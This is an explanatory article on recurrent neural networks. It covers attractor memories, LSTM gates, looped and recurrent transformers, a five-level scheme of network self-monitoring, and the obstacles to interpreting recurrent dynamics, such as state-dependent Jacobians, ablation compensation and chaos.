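# Self-monitoring in recurrent neural networks and why their internal dynamics are hard to interpret

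## How a recurrent network acts on its own state

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a list of numbers, called its state or hidden state, from each step to the next. It computes each new state partly from the previous one, so it works partly on its own earlier results. Such a network is hard to study because its trained weights seldom reveal what the state represents or why it changes as it does. Researchers also can't assume that a network that uses its own state keeps track of its own processing, for example by maintaining a running estimate of how likely its current answer is to be right.

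A feedforward network has no such loop. Its input passes once through a stack of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, describe this as a memoryless map from input to output, meaning that nothing carries over to the next input. If a feedforward network receives the digit 1 twice, it returns the same answer both times, whereas a recurrent network can return a different answer the second time because the first 1 changed its state.

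The simplest recurrent network follows the update rule

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the input at step t and hₜ is the state after that step. The matrix W weights the old state, the matrix U weights the new input, and b adds a constant to each unit. The network then applies the function f to every entry. A common choice is tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A further layer usually computes the output from hₜ. In a network of 100 units, W has 10,000 entries, and any unit can affect any other at the next step.

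The network uses the same W, U and b at every step, so it can conveniently be drawn and trained in unrolled form, with one copy per step and each copy connected to the next. Unrolled over a sequence of 50 inputs, it becomes a feedforward network 50 layers deep whose layers all share their weights. The usual training method, backpropagation through time, runs the unrolled network forward, measures the error in its outputs, and works backwards through the copies to find how each use of a weight contributed to that error. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains that the method then adds up the contributions from all the steps and uses the total to update the shared weight.

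### A one-unit memory

One unit is enough to show how a loop stores something. Take a recurrent weight of 2 and no constant, so that the next state is

h′ = tanh(2h + x)

With x = 0, the update rule has three fixed points, which are states that it maps to themselves while the input stays constant. They are about +0.957, about −0.957, and exactly 0. The fixed point at 0 is unstable, because a state of +0.01 becomes +0.02, then +0.04, and keeps moving away until it reaches +0.957. Near +0.957 or −0.957, one step shrinks a small displacement to about a sixth of its size. These two fixed points are attractors, which are states, or sets of states, towards which nearby states move. Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues (2021), in *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning*, use the standard term basin of attraction for the starting states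 that lead to a given attractor. Here the basins are the positive numbers and the negative numbers.

Start the unit at its negative attractor and apply three different inputs:

| Input | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 once, then 0 | −0.96 | +0.80 | +0.92 | +0.95 | +0.96 | +0.96 |
| +1 once, then 0 | −0.96 | −0.72 | −0.90 | −0.95 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
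| +1 at every step | −0.96 | −0.72 | −0.42 | +0.16 | +0.87 | +0.99 |

The pulse of +3 pushes the state across zero, and the unit then settles at the positive attractor without further input, so it has stored one bit. A single pulse of +1 shifts the state only briefly before it returns to the negative fixed point. If the +1 input stays on, the unit flips at the third step, because the negative fixed point no longer exists under that constant input.

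Knorozova and Ronca (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, proved that any tanh unit with a recurrent weight above 1 can work as a switch of this kind, and derived the input ranges that set it, reset it or leave it unchanged. For a weight of 2, their conditions imply that inputs between about −0.53 and +0.53 preserve the bit however long they last, an input of +2.88 or more makes the state positive from any starting point, and an input of −2.88 or less makes it negative.

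The stability that protects the bit also makes learning harder. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi analysed this conflict in their 1994 paper *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, and Grimes and Erkan explain the argument in their slides on it. If each step at an attractor shrinks a small change to a sixth, ten steps shrink it to less than two parts in a hundred million. Backpropagation through time multiplies the same factors, so an error at step 11 gives almost no indication of how to adjust what happened at step 1. This is called the vanishing gradient problem.

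Attractors still seem to matter for what networks learn. Lambrechts and colleagues found that most classical recurrent networks begin training with a single stable state and learned tasks with long delays only after the number of stable states had grown. Preparing the networks before training to have many reachable attractors greatly improved long-term memory but sometimes reduced precision. The researchers attribute this loss to the way the state moves before it settles. Attractors therefore explain durable storage well, but only part of what a trained network does with its state.

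### Gates

In the one-unit memory, a pulse of +3 has the same effect whatever the unit holds, so a second pulse leaves the state positive. Parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s, needs the same input to have opposite effects in different states, because each 1 must turn "even" into "odd" and "odd" into "even". Knorozova and Ronca proved that no chain of tanh units with positive recurrent weights can do this if each unit reads only itself and the units before it. Units that feed one another in loops can compute parity, and so can a single unit that multiplies its state by the input instead of adding them. For example, with h′ = tanh(2hx), an input of −1 turns a state of +0.957 into −0.957, and a second −1 turns it back.

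Multiplication is also the main device of the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. Alongside hₜ it carries a second list of numbers, the cell state cₜ, with the update

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

In this equation fₜ is the forget gate, iₜ is the input gate and gₜ is the candidate for new content. Each gate has a value between 0 and 1 for every cell, which the network computes from xₜ and hₜ₋₁ using separate weights for each gate. A cell keeps its old content when its forget gate is near 1 and its input gate is near 0, and the opposite setting overwrites it. A third gate, the output gate, controls how much of the cell passes into hₜ, which the network uses to compute the gates at the next step.

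The gates take hₜ₋₁ as an input, so the network's previous state helps control what it keeps. The same input can therefore erase a cell in one context and leave it intact in another. Gates also ease the training problem. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that the error signal passing back along the cell is multiplied mainly by the forget gate, so a gate value near 1 leaves the signal almost undiminished. However, small differences in the forget gate have large effects over many steps. With the input gate shut, a forget gate of 0.99 preserves 37 per cent of a stored value over 100 steps, while one of 0.9 preserves almost nothing.

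### Loops in time, in depth and through text

The networks described so far are recurrent in time, meaning they reuse the same weights at each new input and pass the state forward. Most large language models are instead transformers, which send each token (a word or piece of a word) through a fixed number of layers. An attention mechanism lets every layer look up stored results from earlier tokens, and this store grows with the text. Within this computation, though, no information passes from a deep layer back to a shallow one. If the twentieth layer computes something about token 10, the first layers cannot use that result at token 11.

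A transformer can return results from its deep layers to its first layer only by choosing a token, adding it to the text and reading the longer text at the next step. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out, uses this loop to pass those results back as words. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000, whereas a hidden state may hold thousands of numbers. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) give an example of what can go wrong without a hidden state. They asked the fast version of Gemini 3 to think of a number and reply only "higher" or "lower" to guesses. It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, and no number fits all three answers.

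A looped transformer is recurrent in depth, meaning that it reuses the same layers several times on one input before it produces an output. Each step is another pass over the same text rather than a new token. A block of two layers run eight times does the work of 16 layers with the weights of two. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, describe a common layout in which ordinary layers prepare the input, the repeated block reworks it, and further ordinary layers turn the result into a prediction. Many designs also supply the prepared input again on every pass, a technique called input injection. Mozer and colleagues stress that looping does not remove the limit on tracking a changing situation, because each token still passes through a finite number of layers and every update that depends on the previous one must happen higher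 in the stack.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, tested what recurrence in time adds. They divided eight transformer layers between an encoder, which processes all known tokens at once, and a decoder, which processes tokens in order and receives its own final output from the previous token. They tried five divisions, training each on parity with strings of 3 to 40 bits. Two scored 100 per cent on 256 bits in all three training runs. An ordinary eight-layer transformer scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing, and so did the new design without the feedback. A harder task required tracking the order of five objects through 256 operations, each of which swapped two objects or left the order unchanged. The best division gave the right final order 97 per cent of the time, against under 1 per cent for the ordinary transformer. When the decoder received feedback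 only every fourth token, accuracy stayed at 99 per cent on 64 bits of parity but fell from 100 to 20 per cent on 64 operations of the ordering task.

These results come from small models and artificial tasks, and they show more about what models learn in training than about what their architectures can compute. Mozer and colleagues note that a transformer can in principle compute parity by combining bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes eight layers for 256 bits. The ordinary model had eight layers but did not learn a procedure that worked on longer strings.

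State-space models are another family of models that are recurrent in time. Their update is linear in the state: hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ, where some versions, such as Mamba, recompute the coefficients from each input. Successive linear updates combine into one, so a computer can process many steps in parallel and train the model quickly. However, linearity limits how the state can hold information. For a single unit without tanh, the rule h′ = ah + x has one resting value when a is between 0 and 1, so old content fades. When a = 1, the unit can hold any value but also adds in every disturbance. It cannot have two separate attractors. The state of such a layer also does not set the layer's own coefficients, whereas the state of an LSTM sets its gates, but states in lower layers can influence the coefficients through the input. Mozer and colleagues report that purely linear versions can express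 no more than an ordinary transformer, while some newer variants can express more and still train in parallel.

Recurrence went out of favour largely because it is slow to train. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while a fully recurrent network must process them in order. In one comparison by Zhang and colleagues, removing the feedback made training steps more than four times as fast. Recurrence has returned because chain of thought showed how much a loop adds, and because writing every intermediate result as text uses computation and space in the model's input. Mozer and colleagues argue that routine updates, such as working out which meaning of "bank" applies in a story, belong in the hidden state.

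Another advantage of repeating layers is that it adds depth without adding weights. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters that performed competitively with ordinary models of tens of billions, though it notes that much of the other support comes from theory or small experiments. It is not publicly known how far the leading companies have adopted the idea. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, claims spread that it loops its layers, but Raschka treats them as rumours in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026).

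### Probes and interventions

Researchers use two basic tools to find out what a state contains. One is a probe, which is a simple model (often just a weighted sum) trained to read a chosen quantity from the state. For the one-unit memory, a probe that reports the sign of h recovers the stored bit. Blayney and colleagues trained linear probes after every pass through every layer of their looped models to see where in the computation the answer to a multiple-choice question became readable. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it.

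Researchers can test whether a network uses information in its state by changing the state and observing the later outputs. For example, if changing h from −0.957 to +0.957 by hand alters the later outputs as a real pulse would, the network relies on the bit stored in h. Researchers can also disable part of a network. When Blayney and colleagues disabled a component that produces unusually large activations, the model's normal sequence of processing stages changed.

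### State and self-monitoring

Self-monitoring here means a network's use of information about its own processing. Feedback from the past state is the lowest of five levels, and the highest is a network that can describe its own internal states. The one-unit memory shows the gap between feedback and the higher levels. If it starts at +0.957, a pulse of −3 flips it firmly, while a pulse of −1.95 moves it only to about −0.03, from where it drifts down. Some ten steps later the state is −0.957 in both cases, and it holds no record that the weaker pulse almost failed to flip it.

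Suppose the network had a second unit whose value rose whenever the first came close to zero, and a high value delayed the answer until another pulse arrived. The second unit would then be a monitor signal, a part of the state that carries information about the network's own processing and affects what the network does next. The first unit has a state that affects its later values, but it does not track how well it performed its task.

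## Levels of self-monitoring and what each requires

In the two-unit example, the second unit tracked how close the memory came to failing and could delay the answer. That puts the circuit at the third of five levels:

| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| 1. State feedback | The past state influences the next state. |
| 2. Gated control | The state decides which of its own contents the network keeps, erases or uses. |
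| 3. Performance estimate | A monitor signal tracks confidence, error or progress and changes behaviour. |
| 4. Self-prediction | The network represents how its own state will develop and uses the forecast. |
| 5. Self-report | The network can describe its own internal states, and the description depends causally on them. |

These five levels are a working classification based on earlier research. They are not an established scale, and other orders are possible. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (Ji, Grossmann and Karimi, 2026) divides a generative model's functions into monitoring, evaluation, control and adaptation. The levels here instead sort networks by the information they use about their own processing, because researchers can test for that in a trained network.

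### Where the distinctions come from

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on how people judge their own memory. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. When a student learns a list of words, the object level stores and retrieves them, while the meta level estimates how well the student knows each one and determines when to stop studying. Information flows up to the meta level through monitoring and back down through control. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone and control to speaking. Speaking alone brings back no information, so control also requires monitoring. They contrast this with a "spylike" mechanism, which has information about a system but no power to affect it.

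A monitor can control behaviour without being accurate. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which people studied each item until they were sure of recalling it, and then recalled only 49 per cent of the items. Their inaccurate judgements still determined when they stopped studying.

*What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, 2017) separates self-monitoring from global availability, in which the brain selects one piece of information and makes it available for memory, action and speech. Its example is a car's fuel light. The light comes on, but the car drives past petrol stations marked on its own map. With global availability, the navigation system could use the warning. With self-monitoring, the car would also keep a list of its own subprograms and estimate how likely each was to succeed.

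They argue that each capacity can occur without the other. Typists slow down after a mistake even when they have not consciously noticed it, which is self-monitoring without global availability. People can also have a false memory in mind, ready to report, without an accurate sense of how reliable it is. Global availability is therefore not one of the five levels. A network might pass a value to all of its units without tracking its own performance.

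The idea of a network that represents its own representations comes from *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007), which builds on Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's distinction between knowledge in a network and knowledge for the network. An example of knowledge in a network comes from Hinton, who in 1986 trained a network on the family trees of an Italian and an English family. Some of its units came to represent nationality, although no input marked it. The network could use this knowledge only to answer the questions it was trained on, and no other part of the system could access it.

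To show what an examining part might do, Cleeremans and colleagues trained a network with 20 input units, 5 hidden units and 10 output units to recognise digits. A separate observer network received only the 5 hidden values and learned to reproduce all 35 values in the digit network. After 50 to 100 passes through the digits, the observer had reduced its error further than the digit network had on its own task, so the hidden values contained structure that the digit network could not yet fully use. The observer sent nothing back to the digit network, and Cleeremans (2011), in *The radical plasticity thesis*, accepts that a complete version would need recurrence so that the observer could influence the network it observes.

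### Two conditions on a monitor signal

A signal must meet two conditions to count as a monitor signal. It must carry information about the network's internal processing beyond what the input gives (the information condition), and changing it must change the network's behaviour (the effect condition).

The information condition has a mathematical form. Let m be the signal, z an internal quantity such as whether the current answer is wrong, and x all the inputs so far. The condition is

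I(m; z | x) > 0

This means that among runs with identical inputs, the value of m still helps to predict z. But a network without internal noise that always starts in the same state will go through the same states whenever it receives the same inputs, so z cannot vary for a given x and the quantity is zero for every signal. Researchers have to create the variation themselves by adding noise, starting the network from different states or altering an intermediate result, and then check whether m changes with z.

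Suppose the one-unit memory holds +0.957 and receives a pulse of −1.95 in two runs, and noise leaves the state at −0.03 in one run and −0.40 in the other. A true monitor of close calls rises only in the run that ended at −0.03, while a unit trained to respond to any pulse near −2 rises in both. The trained unit might predict failures quite well in ordinary use, but it fails the information condition because it responds to the difficulty of the input.

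The effect condition rules out signals that a probe can read but the network doesn't use. Ji and colleagues set the same requirement, counting monitoring as metacognitive only if its result is available for later evaluation or control. The effect must also be the right kind. Raising a doubt signal should make the network wait, check or decline to answer. If raising it only switches the answer from "left" to "right", the signal probably carries the answer itself.

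### The smallest circuit at each level

Level 1 requires only one unit with a nonzero recurrent weight. Even without feedback, a network can respond differently to a repeated input if it still has access to earlier inputs. For example, a feedforward network that receives the last five inputs together can respond differently to a second 1, as can a transformer that processes its earlier text again. To rule out this simpler explanation, researchers can change the state while keeping every available input the same, then check whether later states change.

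Level 2 needs a gate that depends on the state. One cell can supply its own:

c′ = σ(20c − 10) c + x

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A stored value of 1 sets the gate to about 0.99995 and survives for a long time. A stored value of 0.2 sets it to about 0.0025 and almost vanishes in one step. The cell therefore keeps only strong content. The simpler explanation is a gate that depends only on the input, such as one that clears the cell at every full stop. The border with Level 1 isn't sharp, because a plain tanh unit also responds differently to the same input depending on its stored value. If researchers cannot find a separate gate that they can hold constant, Level 1 is the safer description.

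A Level 3 circuit has a monitor in addition to the part that does the task. *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory* (2022) describes a very small one that evolved in simulation. A single modulatory neuron, which changes the strength of other connections, tracks whether the network currently holds a memory. The paper maps this neuron's state onto the model of the object level in Nelson and Narens's scheme. The main alternative explanation for an apparent confidence signal is that it detects difficulty in the input, as a unit that responded to every blurred image would. An apparent progress signal may be only a clock that rises by the same amount at each step, regardless of how well the task is going.

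A Level 4 circuit needs a part that predicts what the rest will do. In the one-unit memory, for example, a constant input of +1 flips a negative value at the third step, which destroys the bit. An added unit that fires whenever h + 0.77x is above zero predicts the sign of the memory two steps later, for an input held at 0 or +1. With the +1 input, it fires after the first step, when the memory is at −0.72 and the bit is still readable. The network could then use the mismatch between prediction and memory to copy the bit elsewhere.

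Neuroscientists use a similar design to explain movement. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (Kawato and Cortese, 2021) describes forward models, which receive a copy of a motor command and predict the resulting sensory feedback. A forward model predicts feedback from the body, whereas Level 4 requires a prediction of the network's own state. Cleeremans suggests that the brain also predicts its own state, by learning that activity in one motor area regularly comes before activity in another.

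A network can appear to predict its own future state for two simpler reasons. It may be predicting its next input, which also predicts its state because the state depends on the input. Or its state may change so slowly that the present value is already a good forecast.

At Level 5, an internal state or monitor signal drives an output that describes it. Cleeremans imagines a talking thermostat that announces the temperature and its own decisions, and he argues that the announcements would be a mere addition to its ability to switch the furnace. Such a device could announce its decisions either by reading the position of its own switch or by measuring the temperature and inferring what the switch should be doing. Both methods give the same announcements until the switch jams. If it jams in the off position when the room is cold, a thermostat that reads its switch reports the furnace off, while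 one that relies on the temperature reports it on. A language model can also learn from its training text which descriptions of inner states people expect. Introspection experiments on these models therefore have to show that the description depends on the state itself.

The thermostat that reads its switch meets the definition of Level 5 in a narrow sense, although it has no performance estimate and makes no forecasts. The typists have a performance estimate but do not report it. A network that reaches one level may therefore lack the levels below it, so researchers need to test each level separately.

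### A monitor is always a summary

A monitor can distinguish at most as many classes of network state as it has states of its own. A monitor of 20 binary units has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. A network of 1,000 binary units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 302 digits. Each monitor state must therefore represent 2⁹⁸⁰ network states on average, and training cannot change this.

A larger monitor does not solve the problem. Another 1,000 units could hold a complete copy of the original state, but the network would then have 2,000 units, and nothing would monitor the copy. Reading the state in portions over many steps does not help either, because 20 units must discard one portion to hold the next. The same argument applies to real networks, which store numbers rather than single bits. If each number takes 16 bits, 20 of them can sort states into at most 2³²⁰ classes, while 1,000 of them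 have 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ states. *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, a paper about measurement in physics, cites a related result by Breuer that an observer has different states that it cannot itself tell apart.

In practice, the loss is smaller than these figures, because a trained network may visit only a small share of its possible states. Even a one-bit summary can be very useful if it separates states that lead to right answers from states that lead to wrong ones. Kawato and Cortese treat compression as an advantage, since a system with fewer quantities to consider can learn from fewer examples.

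Compression also causes mistakes. Dehaene and colleagues quote the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who called consciousness "a very imperfect summary" of what the rest of the brain is doing. In their account, the brain processes many possibilities in parallel but passes on only one at a time for report. Information about the alternatives is often lost, which makes people overconfident in what they perceive. A network could make the same mistake if its monitor receives only the selected answer.

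### Whether confidence needs a second-order representation

Researchers disagree about how a system obtains its confidence in a decision. On first-order accounts, the confidence comes from the same signal that produces the decision, while on second-order accounts, the system also needs a representation of how it reached the decision.

Suppose a stimulus moves left (−1) or right (+1) with equal probability. The system receives this value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and answers "right" if the total, X, is above zero. The probability that the answer is correct is then

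1 / (1 + e^(−2|X|))

Confidence depends only on how far the signal, X, lies from the decision boundary, as in the signal-detection models that *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) describes. An X of 0.2 gives 60 per cent confidence, and an X of 1.5 gives 95 per cent.

The best argument for this account is that it explains a lot with few assumptions. The decision signal already contains the effects of weak evidence and internal noise, so confidence can follow both without a separate mechanism. Some judgements that seem to need self-reflection can also be made without it. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* (2022) examined people's sense of having caused an event, which varied with both delay and sensory noise. Both of the models it compared could produce that pattern, but only the second-order model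 required people to estimate their own sensory noise. As the title indicates, the results did not support that extra step.

The main difficulty for the simplest first-order account is error detection. On this account, confidence in a choice between two answers can never fall below 50 per cent, because the system always chooses the answer that its signal favours. Yet people often realise they have made a mistake as soon as they have responded, before anyone tells them.

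Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, account for this with two samples of the evidence. One drives the action, and a confidence process combines the other with the observed action and knowledge of how the samples are correlated. The calculation is the same as for judging someone else's choice. Suppose the samples are uncorrelated, each with a noise of 1, and the system answers "right" while the confidence sample is −1.5. That sample alone puts the probability of rightward motion at about 5 per cent. A decision from one such sample is correct 84 per cent of the time, so the action is also evidence and raises the probability to 21 per cent. The system should therefore conclude that its answer is probably wrong.

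Several findings fit the second-order view. In the 2020 experiments, information about one's own action improved confidence judgements, as Fleming and Daw's model predicts. Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, report that the accuracy of people's self-judgements varies separately from their task performance. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) reviews experiments in which disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation made people worse at judging their performance but left the performance itself intact.

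These brain experiments provide weaker support than they first appear to. They show that confidence depends on additional machinery, but that machinery could simply be reading out the first-order signal. Disrupting it would then make confidence less accurate without affecting decisions, even if both use the same evidence. First-order accounts can also explain some error detection if evidence keeps accumulating after the response. Dehaene and colleagues consider this possible, but think two parallel circuits better explain how quickly people notice errors.

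Continued accumulation is easy for a recurrent network because its state keeps changing after the output. If the network keeps a record of its answer, it can compare that answer with the later state. Both kinds of confidence can therefore reach Level 3, provided the signal meets the two conditions. Claiming that confidence is second-order requires more evidence, such as confidence that adjusts correctly when the noise in the network's own processing changes. Researchers have also built networks that bet on their own answers using a separate observer, which shows that a second-order design can work but not that ordinary training produces one.

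### Theories of consciousness

Some theories of consciousness center on recurrence and others on self-monitoring. Neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that experience arises when later stages of sensory processing send signals back to earlier ones. If feedback were enough in any system, a Level 1 network might have experiences, but the theory is about feedback in brains. Higher-order theories, such as David Rosenthal's, hold that a mental state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. This is closer to Levels 3 to 5. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* (2025) argues that such a representation should capture the computation, not only its current state.

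Cleeremans adds two requirements to the higher-order idea: the system must learn about its own representations through experience, and it must care about some states more than others. The five levels include neither requirement. They also leave out global availability, which Dehaene and colleagues consider necessary alongside self-monitoring.

In the letter *Conscious machines*, Carter, Hohwy, Lamme and colleagues (2018) rejected the approach of Dehaene and colleagues. They argued that neither global availability nor self-monitoring is necessary or sufficient for experience, and that some existing machines would already count as conscious if such processes were strong evidence of it. Dehaene and colleagues replied that this argument assumes what it needs to prove. They pointed to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex can locate objects that they report not seeing. These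 people cannot report what they have located and believe they are guessing, so global availability and self-monitoring both fail along with the experience.

Blindsight shows that the capacities and experience can fail together in humans, but not that a machine with the same capacities has experience. The typists show that some self-monitoring happens without awareness. The two-unit circuit reaches Level 3 with a memory and a detector of close decisions, which few people would regard as evidence of experience. A network's level describes how it uses information about itself, and whether it feels anything depends on which theory of consciousness is right.

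## Why recurrent dynamics resist interpretation

To find out which level a network reaches, researchers need to know what its state represents and how the network uses that information. Unlike neuroscientists, they can read every weight and state value exactly and repeat any run, but turning those numbers into an explanation is hard. Some of the obstacles are practical, in that a suitable analysis exists but takes a lot of work or care. Others are matters of principle and would remain however good the tools became.

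### The same weights do different work in different states

Training fixes the weights, but their effect depends on the network's state. In the one-unit memory, the same recurrent weight of 2 makes small differences grow near zero and shrink near either attractor. This happens because the tanh curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so a unit close to +1 or −1 hardly responds to small changes in its input.

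In a larger network, the Jacobian describes all of these effects together. It is a matrix whose entries give the change in each unit at the next step for a small change in each unit now. For the simple tanh network it is

Jₜ = diag(1 − hₜ²) W

The first factor multiplies each row of W, which holds one unit's incoming weights, by the slope of the tanh curve for that unit. The slope is 1 when the unit's new value is 0 but only about 0.02 when it is 0.99, so a large weight may have almost no effect at a given moment.

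Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs) instead of tanh. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. Every combination of on and off units gives the network a different linear rule. With 16 units there are 65,536 combinations, and with 150 there are about 10⁴⁵.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks, with random noise as input, to imitate a process that jumps at random between hidden conditions, each with its own output probabilities. Without the noise, every run settled at the same fixed point, where nothing corresponded to the separate conditions. With the noise, the state moved around a closed loop, lingering in slow regions linked to different outputs and crossing quickly between them. In "kick-zones" next to the slow regions,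 a small group of units started the crossings. Analyzing only the fixed point would have missed most of these dynamics.

Recurrent dynamics are hard to interpret in practice. Researchers can calculate the Jacobian at any state, but they have to choose the right states, and what they find at one may not hold at another.

### Influence multiplies over steps

In a network of 16 fully connected units, a change in one unit can affect all 16 at the next step, and each of those can affect all 16 at the step after. Over 10 steps, the change can follow 16¹⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) paths. The strength of each path is the product of the ten weights and ten activation function slopes along it.

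The total effect is easy to calculate. Multiplying the ten Jacobians adds up all the paths at once, and following a single starting change takes only 2,560 multiplications. However, the total doesn't show how much each path contributed. Suppose the paths through one group of units raise the output by 5.0 and the paths through another group lower it by 4.9. The total effect is 0.1, so the starting unit seems to have little influence, although blocking either group would change the output greatly.

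In a linear network, the trillion paths can usually be reduced to 16 constants, each raised to the tenth power. This is because the state can be broken down into 16 directions, called eigenvectors, that do not mix, and each step multiplies the value along each direction by a constant. In a nonlinear network, the Jacobian changes as the state moves, so these directions change too. The simplification works only while the state stays in a small region, which is one reason researchers often begin by searching for fixed points. The number of paths becomes a bigger practical problem the farther the state travels.

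### Feedback can hide the effect of removing a part

Researchers often estimate a unit's contribution by disabling it, which they call ablation, and measuring how much performance drops. In a recurrent network, the remaining units keep reacting after the removal and may compensate for the lost unit.

Take two linear units, a and b, whose sum is the output and should match the input x:

a′ = a + ¼(x − a − b)

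b′ = b + ¼(x − a − b)

With x = 1 and equal starting values, each unit settles at 0.5 and provides half of the output. If we then hold b at zero, the output immediately falls to 0.5, but the error drives a up to 0.63 after one step, 0.72 after two and 0.97 after ten. A researcher who measures the output at the tenth step would conclude that b contributes 3 per cent of the output.

Ablation can also exaggerate a unit's role. Suppose the one-unit memory has a constant input of −1, and a second unit with a fixed value of +1 cancels it. Removing the second unit leaves an input of −1, which is outside the range of about ±0.53 that the memory can withstand, so the state always ends up negative, whatever it was before. The second unit therefore appears to store the bit, although its value never changed.

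Removing a unit could reduce a network's performance by upsetting a balance between units, which complicates the common inference that such losses show a solution spread over many units. *Task-Parametrized Dynamics*, a study of networks trained on timing and decision tasks, made this inference after finding that, for most units, removing that unit alone substantially reduced performance. Its finding that no units were specific to one stimulus supports the same interpretation more directly.

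Researchers can guard against these practical errors by recording the output at every step after removing a unit and checking whether the other units change. They can also give the unit a value it had in another run, which disturbs the network less than setting it to zero.

### Small differences can grow

Two runs that start almost identically may end up far apart. If a difference grows at a rate of 0.1 per step, each step multiplies it by e^0.1, or about 1.105. A difference of one millionth then reaches size one in about 138 steps, because ln(1,000,000) / 0.1 ≈ 138. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely, to one billionth, adds only about 69 steps.

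This growth rate is a Lyapunov exponent:

λ = lim (1/t) ln(|δₜ| / |δ₀|), as t → ∞

Here δ₀ is a vanishingly small difference between two states that then receive the same inputs, and δₜ is the difference t steps later. A negative exponent means the two states converge. If the state stays within bounds and the largest exponent is positive, the network is chaotic. At the attractors of the one-unit memory, each step shrinks a difference to about a sixth of its size, so the exponent is about −1.8.

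A state of N numbers has N exponents, because a difference may grow in some directions and shrink in others. *Reconstruction, forecasting, and stability of chaotic dynamics from partial data* (2023) gives a procedure for calculating them in an LSTM. The program runs the network until it has settled into its usual behaviour, then multiplies a set of small displacements from the state by the Jacobian at each step. The displacements would otherwise all turn towards the direction of fastest growth, so at regular intervals the program records how much each has stretched, then resets them to unit length and at right angles to one another. Each exponent is the average logarithm of the stretching, divided by the time between resets.

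Whether a network is chaotic depends first on the size of its weights. *KPFlow* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks collapsed to fixed points when their weights were small and became chaotic when they were large. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, calculated all the Lyapunov exponents for very large networks with random connections and showed that their chaos is extensive, meaning the number of unstable directions rises in proportion to the number of units, so following only a few of them would not be enough to interpret the dynamics.

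Training tends to work against chaos unless the task requires it. Backpropagation through time multiplies the same Jacobians that make small differences between network states grow, and *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) proves that the error signals always explode when the dynamics are chaotic. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024), Huang, Singh and colleagues found orderly dynamics in networks trained on four tasks involving memory, comparison, rhythm and navigation. Networks they trained to predict Lorenz 96, a chaotic system of equations, became chaotic too.

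Whether a network is chaotic can also depend on its input. *A recurrent neural network without chaos* (2016) reports that an LSTM with 228 units, trained on a standard collection of English text, was chaotic when it received no input. This does not show that it was chaotic while processing text, because, as *Advantages of biologically-inspired adaptive neural activation in RNNs during learning* (2020) points out, a network with inputs and the same network without them are different dynamical systems. To learn how a network behaves in use, researchers should calculate its Lyapunov exponents with the inputs it normally receives.

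In a chaotic network, any error in an approximate description of the state eventually grows as large as the state's normal variation, which limits in principle how far ahead researchers can predict from that description. Exact replay is still possible because a computer that repeats the same arithmetic gets the same result. Chaos also complicates interventions, because even a meaningless change to the state eventually alters everything. Researchers therefore need to compare the effects of changing a suspected monitor signal with the effects of random changes of the same size.

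### Information spreads over units and moves between them

A recurrent network can spread a value across several units, and those units can change during a task. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) studies this in a linear network that receives a number and must output it later at a set time. The solution with the smallest weights holds the number in one fixed direction of the network's state. Solutions with the least total activity instead pass it through many directions and amplify it along the way, so most of the activity occurs around the time the output is due.

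A probe can fail when the value it measures moves to another unit. In a chain of five units where each passes three times its value to the next and then returns to zero, an input of 1 produces the values 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81, each in a different unit and at a different step. A probe trained on the second unit at the second step recovers the value perfectly, but one step later that unit is at zero.

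The most active unit is also the wrong unit to change early on. The last unit accounts for 89 per cent of the total squared activity, and the first for about 0.01 per cent. Yet changing the first unit by 0.1 when the number arrives shifts the output by 8.1. The same change to the last unit at that moment has no effect, because it disappears before the output is due. Principal component analysis, a common method that keeps the directions in which the state varies most, would discard the first unit as noise.

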